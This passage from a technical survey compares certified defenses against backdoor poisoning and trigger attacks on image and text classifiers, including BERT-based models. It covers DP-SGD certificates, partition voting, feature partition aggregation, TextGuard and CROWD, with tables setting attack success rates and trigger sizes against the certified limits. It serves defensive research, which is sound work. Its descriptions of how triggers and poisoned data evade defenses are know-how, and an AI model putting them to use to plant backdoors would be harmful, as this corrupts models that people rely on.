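Suppose there are two classes and p1 = 0.9. The total shift must then stay below Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. Without a trigger in the test input, the defender can certify about 26 additions or removals. If the attacker can also move the test input by one sigma, the defender can certify about 16.

Under this approximation, four times as many training steps double the shift from each changed example, which halves the number of changed examples the defender can certify against. In experiments by Saxena and colleagues, the certificates also became weaker with more passes through the data.

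With DP-SGD, an added training image with a white square counts the same as any other added image, however bright the square is. But the square in the test image still requires a lot of input noise. For the earlier 3 by 3 square, which has length 3, a certificate at p1 = 0.9 would need a sigma above 2.3, even without poisoned data.

### A formula for partition voting

Partition voting doesn't need numerical composition. Saxena and colleagues treat it as a procedure that picks one of the m partitions uniformly at random and uses the model trained on it. If the attacker has changed r partitions, the procedure picks a changed one with probability r/m, and the proof assumes that the resulting model completely reveals the attack. If the procedure picks an unchanged partition, the model is the same as before the attack, and only the test input can differ.

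If the noise on the test input has the profile H_input(β), the joint profile is therefore

r/m + (1 - r/m) × H_input(β).

This works for any random change to the test input whose profile the defender can calculate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the standard bound for Gaussian noise, which holds for any model. If a label has probability p on noisy copies of the original input, it keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - ℓ/sigma) after a change of length ℓ. Together with partition voting, the worst case for the leading label becomes

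(1 - r/m) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 - (1 - p1)/(1 - r/m)) - ℓ/sigma).

Suppose there are two classes and 100 partitions, p1 is 0.9, and the attacker changes ten partitions and moves the test input by one sigma. The ten poisoned models now output the other label. In the worst case, they made none of the original errors, so the other 90 models had an error rate of 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%. Moving the input by one sigma raises that to 41.3%. The 90 models still output the leading label 58.7% of the time, and 0.9 × 0.587 is about 0.53, which is a majority, so the prediction is safe.

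With 20 changed partitions, the same calculation gives 0.45 and the certificate fails. If the input moves by only half a sigma, the result for 20 changed partitions is 0.59.

| Changed partitions (r) | No change to the input | Half a sigma | One sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Largest certified r | 39 | 30 | 13 |

If the input is unchanged, the result is the same as for an ordinary vote of 90 to 10. Partition voting certifies 39 changed examples without a trigger, compared with about 26 for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. When the input moves by one sigma, it certifies 13, compared with about 16 for DP-SGD. This comparison assumes that both methods reach p1 = 0.9, which they may not do on the same task.

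The theorem counts a replaced training example as one change, which is correct if the example's position in the dataset determines its partition. If a hash of its content determines the partition instead, one replacement can change two partitions. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) derives the same bound and counts each replacement twice in that case. Ten replacements can then change 20 partitions, which in the one-sigma example would leave 0.45, not enough for a certificate.

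The formula uses only the overall share of correct answers, so its bound has to cover the case where all the unpoisoned models are equally unreliable. Suppose instead that 90 models are right on 99.3% of the noisy copies and the other ten are always wrong, which still gives an overall share of about 0.9. After a one-sigma change, each of the 90 good models is still right at least 92.7% of the time. Even if the attacker also poisons ten of them, the other 80 give the leading label a share of about 0.74, compared with 0.53 from the formula. A defender could probably certify more by measuring each model separately, as PECAN does with its certifier, but that would take many more noisy copies.

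As with PECAN, the defender can reuse the m models for any number of test inputs. However, this method has to estimate p1 from random copies of the input, so each certificate again has a small chance of being wrong.

### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Saxena and colleagues tested DP-SGD and partition voting with an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. The certificates cover only the MNIST or CIFAR-10 images used afterward, so they don't protect against a backdoor already planted in the pretrained network.

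| Attack | Dataset | DP-SGD, passes through the data | Partition voting, number of partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions and removals only | CIFAR-10 | 8, 10, 12 and 15 | 100 |
| Additions and removals only | MNIST | 8, 10, 12 and 15 | 100, 150 and 200 |
| Additions and removals, and a changed test input | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100 |
| Additions and removals, and a changed test input | MNIST | 8 | 100 and 130 |
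| Small changes to training images and the test input | MNIST | 8 | – |

The paper plots certified accuracy as curves and gives no values in the text or tables. In the tests without a trigger, it reports better results than the previous analysis of DP-SGD. For the joint tests, it compares the two methods at several sizes of input change but does not say which performs better. As with PECAN, 100 partitions can certify at most 50 additions or removals.

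The choice of network matters more for DP-SGD than for ordinary training, since the noise makes learning harder. Saxena and colleagues averaged the gradient for each image over 50 altered versions of it, which is known to make private training more accurate. They also kept the network's normalization statistics fixed at their pretrained values, because normalizing over a batch would let one image affect the gradients of others. This gave much better accuracy than the usual replacement for batch normalization.

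In the last test in the table, the attacker can change existing training images only slightly, so the defender adds noise to the training images as well as to the gradients. If the noisy versions of the original and altered images are the same, the attack has no effect on training. For one image altered by one standard deviation of the noise, the random draws can be paired so that the two versions match 62% of the time. The bound then takes the profile for replacing the image and multiplies it by 0.38, the probability that the versions differ.

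The advantage shrinks quickly as the attacker alters more images. If 25 images each change by one sigma, the combined change has a length of five sigma, and the factor rises from 38% to 98.8%. The theorem is unclear about whether its length refers to one image or to all of them together, but the proof needs the combined length. Using the length for one image would give too large a radius.

For this test, the noise on the images had a sigma of 0.2, and the attacker could change the test image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to change one pixel by 51 of the 255 steps between black and white, or every pixel in a 3 by 3 square by 17 steps.

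### An error in earlier certificates

Saxena and colleagues also found a mistake in Liu and colleagues' 2023 certificate for DP-SGD, which covered only poisoned training data. Liu and colleagues assumed in their proof that r changed examples together could shift the sum of gradients by at most 1, but each example can shift it by 1, so the total shift can be as large as r. The published radii were therefore larger than the proof justified.

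The corrected version of that analysis divides the noise scale by r and treats any batch that contains one of the r examples as if it contained all of them. With ten examples and the CIFAR-10 settings, only 2.5% of batches contain any, and about 99% of those contain just one. The corrected bound still uses a shift of ten for every one of these batches, against a noise scale of 3. The privacy profile accounts for how many changed examples each batch contains, so it avoids this overestimate.

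### What the certificates cost

As with BagFlip, a defender who uses DP-SGD must train many models to estimate p1. On CIFAR-10, eight passes with 50 versions of each image require about 20 million gradients per model. The defender can train the models in parallel and in advance, but even if all 1,000 models agreed, the certificate would cover only about 50 added or removed training examples, with no trigger in the test input, by the same approximation as before.

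The calculation also takes longer as the poisoning budget grows, because a budget of r changes requires checking r + 1 cases. Saxena and colleagues consider this manageable for moderate budgets. They also list lower accuracy as a limitation, and expect better training methods to reduce the accuracy loss.

### Noise on the data instead of the gradients

Rose and Oprea use the same kind of profile but make no assumption about how the model learns. They draw a random sample of the training data, as in BagFlip, and add noise to the sample and the test input. The defender can use Gaussian noise, which BagFlip can't handle, and can set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each one, the labels and the test input.

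If a sample contains c poisoned examples and every change has length ℓ, the sample and the test input differ from the clean ones by a total length of ℓ × √(c + 1). The defender calculates the Gaussian profile for each c and averages the profiles, weighted by how often each c occurs. In the earlier BagFlip example with 600 poisoned MNIST images, the total length is 1.41ℓ for a sample with one poisoned image, compared with 24.5ℓ when noise is added to the whole training set.

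They tested this on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with changes of length 1 to the poisoned training images and the test image. With 2% of the training images poisoned, certified accuracy was above 45%, whereas Gaussian noise over the whole training set gave no useful certificates once more than 0.5% were poisoned. That is a large improvement, but always answering "1" would score slightly higher than 45%.

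The benefit of limiting the size of each training change shrinks quickly as the limit grows. In tests on MNIST without a trigger at test time, certified accuracy was much higher than with bagging alone when the changes had length 1, but most of that advantage was gone at length 2.

The method also reproduces BagFlip's certificates with much less computation when the trigger is small. For a one-pixel trigger on MNIST with k = 100, it takes on the order of k²s² steps, or about 10,000, while BagFlip needs about 6.6 billion. The defender still has to train the models, and Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 for MNIST. They say they do not yet understand well how to balance smaller samples against more noise.

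## Dividing pixels among models, and certificates for word triggers

Most of the joint certificates so far weaken with every additional poisoned example. FullCert lets the attacker alter the whole training set, but only by tiny amounts. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, by Hammoudeh and Lowd, avoids both limits by dividing the features, rather than the training examples, among the models. The attacker may put a trigger of any strength on every training example, as long as the trigger stays within a few features.

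### One pixel, one model

Feature partition aggregation assigns each feature to exactly one of m models. For images, each model trains on all the labels and the pixels at its own few positions in every training image. At test time, it receives the pixels at those positions in the test image, and the models vote.

Suppose we divide the pixels of MNIST images among 25 models, and an attacker turns the same three pixels white in every training image and in the test image. Those pixels belong to at most three models. At least 22 models therefore train on the same data and receive the same test pixels as they would without the attack. Because training is repeatable, they also cast the same votes.

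A trigger on s fixed features can therefore change at most s votes, whether the attacker poisons one training example or all of them. If the vote on the clean data is 19 to 6, six changed votes make it 13 to 12 and the prediction stays the same. A seventh would reverse the prediction, so the certified radius is six features. The formula is the same as in partition voting, with features in place of examples.

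This is a joint certificate, as Hammoudeh and Lowd claim. Their definition covers changes to the training features and the test input together. They describe the method as the first to give non-trivial guarantees against poisoning, test-time attacks and backdoors at once, but this overlooks BagFlip. The only earlier method they credit with covering all three is RAB, whose guarantee, by their own summary, compares predictions on the same triggered input and is therefore weaker.

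The main example is a dataset whose features come from different sources, such as a network of sensors. Someone who controls one sensor can falsify its readings in every training example and every later input. Voting among models trained on different partitions of the examples gives no protection here, because every partition can contain false readings.

### Moving triggers and changed labels

The certificate counts each feature once, no matter how many examples the attacker changes it in. If the trigger moves between examples, every feature it covers in any position counts. A white square of 3 by 3 pixels in a fixed place uses nine features. If the attacker sometimes shifts it by one pixel to the right, down or both, the four positions together cover 16 pixels. An ensemble of 25 models can certify at most 12 features, so it cannot certify against a trigger that moves even this little. BagFlip,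 in contrast, allows the attacker to change different features in every poisoned example but limits the number of poisoned examples.

The main theorem assumes that the attacker can't change labels, because every model trains on all the labels and a single wrong one could in principle affect every vote. The theorem also compares training sets of equal size, so it doesn't limit the effect of adding a new example. As with BagFlip, the theorem covers the malware attack if we compare the poisoned feed with the same programs without the signature. A three-feature signature then affects at most three models, which helps explain why this method let through so little malware in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

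For attackers who do change labels, Hammoudeh and Lowd give two variants. The first also divides the training examples, so that each model trains on its own features of its own examples. The second divides only the labels, so that each model trains on its own features of every example, with most of the examples treated as unlabeled. In both variants, one changed label counts as much as one changed feature.

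The defender still needs many models. An attack that puts a one-pixel trigger on 100 images and changes their labels counts as 101 changes, so withstanding it requires an ensemble of more than 200 models. The original method needs only three models to withstand the same trigger if the attacker leaves the labels correct.

The variants should also assign examples to models based on something the attacker can't alter, such as an example's fixed position in the dataset. The paper lets the assignment depend on the examples' features and labels. An attacker who changes one feature in many examples could then move them all to different models, and the count of one changed feature would be far too low.

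### Certified pixels and lost accuracy

Hammoudeh and Lowd measure the median number of certified features over all test inputs, ranking misclassified inputs below all others. A median of 12 on MNIST means at least half the test images are classified correctly and certified against 12 changed pixels. On CIFAR-10, a pixel counts as one feature even if the attacker changes all three of its color values.

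In two of their datasets, the target is a number instead of a label. For Weather it is a temperature, and a prediction within 3°C counts as correct. For Ames it is the price of a house, with a margin of 15%. The ensemble outputs the median of its models' predictions.

| Dataset | Features | Models (m) | Median certified features | Normal accuracy, ensemble | Normal accuracy, one ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
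| MNIST | 784 | 60 | 12 | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 115 | 13 | 62.4% | 95.4% |
| Weather | 128 | 21 | 4 | 76.1% | 92.6% |
| Ames | 352 | 21 | 3 | 65.5% | 88.1% |

The loss of accuracy is large because each model sees so few pixels. With 60 models, each gets about 13 pixels of an MNIST digit, and with 115, each gets about nine pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Hammoudeh and Lowd say the certificates reduce accuracy only slightly, but they compare the method with randomized ablation, a test-time defense that also hides most of the features and is already much less accurate than an ordinary model. Randomized ablation certified medians of 10 pixels on both image datasets and one feature on the other two datasets, and it doesn't cover the training data.

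The table shows the settings with the highest medians, which are not always the best choice. On MNIST, using 25 models gives a median of 10 and a normal accuracy of 96.1%. At least half the test images are safe against a 3 by 3 square in a fixed place, even if the attacker puts it on all 60,000 training images. The Gaussian method needed an unworkable amount of noise to cover the same square in just 100 images. On CIFAR-10, using 25 models gives a median of eight and an accuracy of 78.6%.

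Using more models doesn't always improve the certificates. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, the median drops to five because the individual models are often wrong. For a larger patch of 5 by 5 pixels, 180 models certified 41% of the test images, compared with 60% for a specialized defense that considers only patches in the test image.

Which pixels a model gets also matters. Neighboring pixels are often nearly identical, so a model learns more from pixels spread over the whole image. With m models, giving each model every m-th pixel raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with a random division. But some values of m work badly. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so with 64 models, each would see pixels from only one column.

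Part of the result on images comes from a better voting rule, which Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted from work on poisoning. Ordinary voting does not use the votes for labels outside the top two. The better rule adds a run-off between the top two labels, in which every model's vote goes to whichever of the two it scores higher.

Suppose 25 models look at a handwritten 3, and ten vote for "3", six for "5", five for "8" and four for "9". Three changed votes could put "5" ahead by nine to seven, so ordinary voting certifies two changed pixels. In a run-off, suppose 18 models prefer "3" to "5" and to each of the others. The attacker would need at least six changes to win the second round, but only four to keep "3" out of it. Moving two of its votes to "5" and two to "8" leaves "3" in third place with six votes. The run-off therefore certifies three changed pixels, if ties go to the lower digit. This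 rule raised the median from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

The certificates are deterministic, and the same models can be used for any number of test inputs. With 115 models, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about seven milliseconds. Training such an ensemble took about ten times as long as training for randomized ablation, although a defender with enough hardware can train all the models in parallel.

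### Words as features

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to text classification. A hash function assigns each word to one of m groups, so a word is in the same group wherever it appears. Each model trains on one group's words from every training text, along with the text's label. At test time, each model receives only its group's words from the test text, and the models vote on the label.

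Before training and prediction, the method also sorts the words in each group into a fixed order. This removes the original word order, so an attacker gains nothing by rearranging a sentence. Only the words in a text and how often each appears still matter. Every word in the vocabulary then works like one feature in the method of Hammoudeh and Lowd, and the same proof applies.

In text, though, a trigger can appear anywhere. A pixel's position determines which model receives it, but for words only the word itself matters. An attacker can insert "actually" at the beginning of one review and in the middle of another, or repeat it five times, and it still counts as one trigger word.

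Suppose nine models vote on a bad film review, seven for "negative" and two for "positive". The attacker has added the words "actually" and "indeed" to hundreds of positive reviews in the training data and now adds them to this one. If the hash puts "actually" in group 3 and "indeed" in group 8, only models 3 and 8 ever receive either word. In the worst case, both had voted "negative" and now switch. "Negative" still wins five to four, so the certificate covers two words.

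With an initial vote of six to three, the same two words could reverse the result. If both words landed in the same group, only one model could change, but the certificate can't rely on this because an attacker who knows the hash function can choose words from different groups. Nine groups can certify at most four words, and seven groups can certify at most three.

Pei and colleagues define the attack as inserting trigger words and rearranging the text. The same reasoning could also cover removed words if the defender counts every word the attacker adds or removes anywhere in the data. An attacker who replaces different words in every text would soon exceed the limit.

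With more groups, each model gets fewer words. The film reviews in SST-2, one of the three datasets in the tests, average about 19 words, so nine groups would get about two words each. When a text of 14 different words is split among seven groups, each group has a 12% chance of getting no words.

### Relabeled texts

If the attacker doesn't change any labels, TextGuard's guarantee covers both poisoned training data and triggered test inputs. But many backdoor attackers take texts from other classes, add the trigger and change the label to the one they want. The wrong labels then reach all m models, as in feature partition aggregation.

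Pei and colleagues deal with this by using a training set with wrong labels but no trigger words as the certificate's point of comparison, instead of the clean training set. The proof shows that the trigger adds no further harm, and the harm from the labels appears as lower accuracy. RAB's guarantee also leaves out changed labels, but TextGuard covers the trigger in the test input as well.

The experiments relabeled randomly chosen texts. A real attacker can choose the texts whose wrong labels do the most damage, and the proof would then apply to a different reference set, possibly with lower accuracy. The certified accuracy for changed labels therefore describes random relabeling, not the worst case over all possible attacks.

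The table gives certified accuracy with seven groups on HSOL, a set of short texts labeled "normal" or "toxic". The attacker wants the model to label normal texts as toxic, and the figures include only texts whose true label is normal.

| Share of training texts relabeled | No trigger | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
| 10% | 76.1% | 56.2% | 32.2% | 12.3% |
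| 20% | 51.5% | 35.4% | 21.4% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 39.0% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 3.5% |

With ordinary training and 10% poisoned texts, a one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Any figure well above that is an improvement, but certified accuracy falls quickly with each word added to the trigger. We can't compare these percentages with the 50% that random guessing would give, since a program that always answered "normal" would score 100% on normal texts.

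The first column shows how much the wrong labels reduce accuracy on texts without the trigger. An ordinary model trained on the backdoored data, with 30% of the texts poisoned, still classified 95% of these texts correctly. It could learn that the wrong labels go with the trigger word. Most of TextGuard's models never receive that word, which protects them from the backdoor but also makes the wrong labels look like ordinary examples.

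With one trigger word and 10% of the texts relabeled, the best certified accuracy was 36.2% on SST-2, 60.1% on HSOL and 75.0% on AG's News, which contains news items in four categories. AG's News has the longest texts, averaging 38 words, and the largest training set, with 108,000 texts. Pei and colleagues also tested bagging and partition voting over examples. With only 1% of the texts poisoned, the certified accuracy of these methods was zero on SST-2 and AG's News and at most 12.4% on HSOL. On SST-2, 1% is 69 texts, more than those ensembles could tolerate while remaining accurate.

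The HSOL figures assume that the attacker uses the same trigger for all test texts, which reaches the same groups every time. For two words and seven groups, there are 21 possible pairs of groups. The defender calculates the accuracy for each pair and reports the lowest. Without relabeling, this gave a certified accuracy of 40.0% for two-word triggers, up from 33.3% when the worst pair was assumed separately for each text. If an attacker used different triggers for different texts, the 33.3% figure would apply.

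### Word, sentence and syntactic attacks

Pei and colleagues also tested TextGuard against actual attacks, but they used a modified version that the proof no longer covers. This version gives every model the whole test text in its original order. In the training data, it divides only suspicious words among the models and gives every model the rest. To find suspicious words, it trains an ordinary model and looks for words whose removal strongly changes that model's internal representation of many texts.

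This makes the models much more useful, but the trigger again reaches all of them at test time. Like training-only certificates used against backdoors, the defense then assumes that a model trained without the trigger will ignore it.

The table gives the share of triggered texts that received the attacker's label after the attacker poisoned and relabeled 10% of the training texts:

| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | AG's News |
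|---|---|---|---|
| A word | 15.7% | 12.1% | 1.6% |
| A sentence | 19.1% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| A sentence structure | 35.4% | 44.2% | 33.0% |

Without a defense, the word and sentence triggers worked almost every time, and the structural trigger worked on 89% to 99.8% of texts. Some of the attacks' remaining successes under the defense are ordinary errors, since the defended models also misclassify about 10% of clean texts on SST-2 and 8% to 9% on the other two datasets. Some filters did slightly better against particular attacks. One that removes training texts with suspicious words reduced the success rate of word triggers on AG's News to 0.8%, but hardly affected sentence triggers on HSOL.

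The structural attack uses a language model to rewrite each text in a chosen grammatical form. It can add and remove many words, so the proof doesn't cover it. With 30% of the HSOL texts poisoned and relabeled, the attack succeeded 60.6% of the time. The proof also doesn't cover the sentence attack if its words reach more groups than the vote can tolerate.

An attacker who knew the method and chose three words from three different groups succeeded on 23.2% of the HSOL texts, compared with 9.7% for the original attack. The defense therefore classified 76.8% correctly, while the certified accuracy for three words was 12.3%. This gap is a poor measure of how loose the proof is, because the two figures come from different classifiers. Each model in the certified classifier is given a few sorted words, whereas the attacked classifier takes the full text.

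All the models in these tests start from BERT, a widely used pretrained language model. A backdoor already inside BERT would reach every model, so the vote could not rule it out. Pei and colleagues leave attacks on the model itself to future work.

### Noise instead of groups

Randomized smoothing is another option for text. *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) uses it to certify language models against backdoor triggers without needing to know a model's architecture or internal workings. This helps a defender who gets a finished model from someone else and can't retrain it on divided data.

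Random word deletion shows how smoothing differs from TextGuard. Suppose the defender makes many copies of a test text, deletes each word independently with probability 0.9, and takes a vote over the model's answers. If the attacker has inserted s words, the noise deletes all of them with probability 0.9^s. The remaining text then has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the original, so the leading label has probability at least 0.9^s × p1, where p1 is its probability on noisy copies of the original.

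With two classes and p1 = 0.95, this stays just above one half for six inserted words. With seven, no value of p1 is high enough. Each copy of a 19-word review keeps about two words. TextGuard with nine groups gives each model the same number, and its limit is four words. But the limit with noise counts every occurrence of an inserted word, so one word repeated seven times exceeds it, whereas TextGuard counts that word once.

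This kind of certificate can also cover words that the attacker removes. Each removed word multiplies the error rate by at most 1/0.9, so removing a word weakens the certificate much less than inserting one. Together, the rules for inserted and removed words bound the effect of any given number of insertions, deletions and replacements, a number known as the edit distance between two texts.

However, noise on the test text alone guarantees something different from the two promises described at the start:

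A(D', x') = A(D', x).

The same poisoned training data appears on both sides, so this guarantees only that the trigger can't change the model's answer. Poisoning may already have made the answer on the original text wrong. To cover both poisoning and triggers, the defender also needs a training-only certificate for that text, A(D', x) = A(D, x).

Adding the same noise to the training data doesn't solve the problem if the attacker has poisoned many texts. Suppose the attacker inserts the same word once into each of 69 SST-2 training reviews and the test review. The noise removes all 70 copies with probability 0.9^70, or about 0.06%, far too low for a certificate. In TextGuard, those 70 copies affect only one model. Training on small random samples, as in BagFlip, would leave fewer copies for the noise to remove.

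### From labels to generated text

TextGuard and CROWD certify classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. A model that generates text chooses many tokens (words or parts of words) in sequence, each from a vocabulary of many thousands. In principle, several models could vote on each token. If every vote had a certificate for the same two trigger words, the whole output would stay the same. The first token would not change, so the second vote would start from the same text apart from the trigger, and the same reasoning would apply to each later token.

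One close vote would be enough to break this chain, and open-ended text has many places where several continuations are about equally good. TextGuard's models would also generate text poorly, because a few words in a fixed order can be enough to recognize a bad review but not to continue a sentence.

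## Certified trigger sizes beside the triggers attackers use

Some attacks on text classifiers use a single rare word as the trigger, and TextGuard can certify against a trigger of that size. Other attacks put a patch on an image, blend a second image into it, or rewrite a whole sentence. To compare the sizes of these triggers with the certified sizes, we have to measure both in the same units.

### Measuring a trigger

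BagFlip and feature partition aggregation measure a trigger by the number of features it changes, while certificates based on Gaussian noise use its Euclidean length. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a trigger that changes s grayscale pixels has a length of at most √s. A color pixel has three values, so the limit for color is √(3s). A full-contrast patch of 3 by 3 pixels therefore has a length of 3 in grayscale and up to 5.2 in color.

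*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts image triggers into patches, blended patterns, meaningful objects such as glasses, and transformations of the whole image. The BadNets attack uses a patch. In a blended attack, the attacker mixes each image with a second picture or pattern. If the pattern makes up 10% of the mixture, no color value changes by more than 0.1, but nearly all of them change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so the length of the total change can reach 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. That can be larger than the change made by the nine-pixel patch in full color.

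WaNet, a 2021 attack, warps the image by shifting parts of it slightly. The length of the resulting change depends on the image, and is zero for a uniformly gray one. If the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half white, moving the boundary by half a pixel changes 32 pixels by half the full range. The change then has a length of 4.9, although few people would notice it.

| Trigger | How much it changes | Largest Euclidean length |
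|---|---|---|
| One grayscale pixel | 1 of 784 pixels | 1 |
| 3 by 3 patch on MNIST | 9 of 784 pixels | 3 |
| 3 by 3 patch on CIFAR-10 | 9 of 1,024 pixels | 5.2 |
| 4 by 4 BadNets patch on MNIST | 16 of 784 pixels | 4 |
| 8 by 8 BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 | 64 of 1,024 pixels | 13.9 |
| 10% blend on CIFAR-10 | Up to all 1,024 pixels | 5.5 |
| Warp on CIFAR-10 | Up to all 1,024 pixels | 55.4, usually far less |
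| Malware signature | 3 of 2,351 features | Not meaningful |
| Rare word | 1 word | – |
| Inserted sentence with five different words | 5 words | – |
| Sentence rewritten in another structure | Possibly most of the words | – |

The two BadNets sizes come from the PECAN experiments. Euclidean length is a poor measure of the malware signature's size because file features have different scales, and a change of 1,000 may be trivial in one feature and enormous in another.

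Triggers that rewrite a sentence change many words, however the changes are counted. If the attacker replaces six words, a certificate that counts deletions and insertions separately has to cover 12 changes. A reader may see only an ordinary sentence with unusual grammar.

### What the certificates cover

The table lists the main joint certificates and the largest triggers for which experiments gave useful results. RAB is missing because its guarantee compares predictions on the same triggered input.

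| Method | Dataset | Certified trigger | Poisoned training data | Certified accuracy | Attack within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Digits 1 and 7 | 1 pixel | 1 of 100 images, label correct | 36% | One-pixel trigger |
| BagFlip | Digits 0 and 1 | 1 pixel | 3%, labels correct | 91.9% | One-pixel trigger |
| BagFlip | Two CIFAR-10 classes | 1 color value | 0.2%, labels correct | 29.2% | None in the first table |
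| Sampling with Gaussian noise | Digits 1 and 7 | Length 1 | 2%, changes of length 1 | Above 45% | One-pixel trigger |
| FullCert | Digits 1 and 7 | 0.0001 per pixel | All images, labels correct | 60% | None |
| PECAN | EMBER malware files | 3 features | 0.1%, any change | 42.4% | Malware signature |
| Feature partition aggregation | MNIST | 12 pixels | All images, labels correct | At least 50% | 3 by 3 patch in a fixed place |
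| Feature partition aggregation | CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | All images, labels correct | At least 50% | 3 by 3 patch in a fixed place |
| Feature partition aggregation | CIFAR-10 | 25 pixels | All images, labels correct | 41.0% | 5 by 5 patch in a fixed place |
| TextGuard | AG's News | 1 word | 10%, relabeled at random | 75.0% | Rare word |
| TextGuard | HSOL, normal texts | 3 words | Any share, labels correct | 15.3% | Trigger of up to three words |

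The certificates therefore cover some triggers that attackers use. PECAN covers the complete malware attack for 42.4% of clean test files, and TextGuard covers a rare word for most news items. None of the certificates covers the 8 by 8 patch, the 10% blend, an ordinary warp or a rewritten sentence at a useful accuracy.

The table omits Saxena and colleagues because they report their joint results only as curves. Their limit of 0.2 for the MNIST test image would cover a pattern blended over the whole image at a strength of 0.7% or less, which changes each pixel by less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

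Some of these rows can't be ranked against each other. A one-pixel certificate covers any change to one grayscale pixel. A Euclidean certificate of length 1 covers those changes and also many faint patterns over the whole image. In the BagFlip paper, Zhang and colleagues treat the two limits as the same when they compare BagFlip with RAB. They report a certified accuracy of 96.5% for BagFlip and zero for RAB on the digits 0 and 1 with 1.5% of the training data poisoned. BagFlip's result is still stronger for one-pixel triggers, because it covers the test input as well, but RAB has to cover a wider range of pixel changes in this comparison.

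The same guarantee can also sound very different depending on how the pixels are counted. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe their 25-pixel certificate on CIFAR-10 as protection against 1.25 million changed pixels, because the attacker may change those 25 positions in all 50,000 training images. They put RAB's limit at three pixels in total. Both counts for the 25-pixel certificate are correct, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who uses a 26th position, even if the attacker makes far fewer than 1.25 million changes.

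### Does the nine-pixel patch fit?

Feature partition aggregation covers a 3 by 3 patch in a fixed place for at least half the MNIST test images. On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd certify a median of ten pixels at 75.0% normal accuracy, so the method also covers the nine-pixel patch for at least half the test images there.

But the certificate holds only if the attacker leaves the labels correct. In BadNets, as Abbasi and colleagues describe it, the attacker puts the patch on a few training images and relabels them. The variants of feature partition aggregation that allow changed labels would need at least 119 models to withstand a nine-pixel patch on 50 relabeled images.

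Some attackers keep the labels correct but may alter the images beyond adding the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack that uses adversarial perturbations or a generative model to make correctly labeled images harder to learn from. Those extra changes can affect every pixel, and they all count toward the limit. The covered attack is simpler, with the attacker only adding the patch to images that already have the target label. The malware attack works this way, with features instead of pixels.

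BagFlip allows the patch to move but can certify only small patches. With two classes, q = 0.8 and no poisoned training data, it can certify at most four changed pixels in the test image, even if all 1,000 models agree. With q = 0.7 the limit rises to nine, but certifying nine requires a label probability of at least 99.28%, and 1,000 unanimous votes give a lower bound of only 99.31%. That leaves almost no room for poisoned training images or for the Bonferroni correction.

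PECAN has no trouble with relabeled images, but it needs a test-time certifier that can handle a nine-pixel patch.

### A ceiling set by test-time attacks

If the attacker leaves the training data alone, a joint certificate guarantees ordinary robustness to test-time attacks, as Zhang and colleagues point out in the PECAN paper. A joint certificate for a trigger of a given size therefore also covers test-time attacks of that size. Allowing poisoned data as well can only lower the certified accuracy.

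The BagFlip results on two CIFAR-10 classes show how much of the loss comes from each part:

| Setting | Normal accuracy | Trigger only | Trigger and 0.1% poisoned | Trigger and 0.2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8 | 73.1% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 6.8% |
| q = 0.7 | 71.7% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 29.2% |

At q = 0.7, covering one changed color value in the test image lowers certified accuracy by about 31 percentage points, even with no poisoned training data. Also covering the poisoning of 0.2% of the training images lowers it by another 12 points. A better method for bounding the effect of poisoned data could recover at most those 12 points.

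The ceiling rises when researchers improve test-time defenses, including through joint methods. Feature partition aggregation, a joint method, certified more pixels than randomized ablation, which covers only the test image. It is still subject to this ceiling because its certificate also holds against an attacker who doesn't touch the training data.

The usual certificates are stricter than a typical backdoor attack requires, because they cover attackers who choose a new trigger for every test input, while a typical attacker plants one trigger and reuses it. TextGuard's certified accuracy for two-word triggers rose when its proof assumed a single trigger for all texts. The same assumption could raise certified accuracy for patches, but the certificates would no longer cover attacks that tailor the trigger to each image.

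### Patches have a shape

A certificate for nine arbitrary pixels covers far more attacks than a defender needs if the trigger is a patch. A 3 by 3 square fits into a 32 by 32 image in 900 positions, but there are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to choose any nine pixels. The certificate has to hold for all of them, even if the most damaging nine pixels are scattered across the image.

Patch defenses rely on the altered pixels being next to each other. Derandomized smoothing, a method from 2020, can classify an image many times while showing the model only one narrow vertical strip each time. Suppose the image is 32 columns wide and a four-column strip starts at each column, wrapping around at the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches eight of the 32 strips, so it can change at most eight predictions. A vote of 25 to 7 is therefore safe, since switching eight votes would still leave the original class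 ahead 17 to 15.

Each strip in this example contains 128 neighboring pixels. In feature partition aggregation with 180 models, each model gets only five or six pixels, spread over the image. A 5 by 5 patch reaches a smaller share of those models (25 of 180), but the models are much less accurate.

The strips help only against some shapes. A patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches 27 of the 32 strips, which is enough to overturn any vote. If the same patch stands upright, it touches only four. This probably explains the wide range for derandomized smoothing in the comparison by Hammoudeh and Lowd, who tested square patches and all eight possible rectangles of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10:

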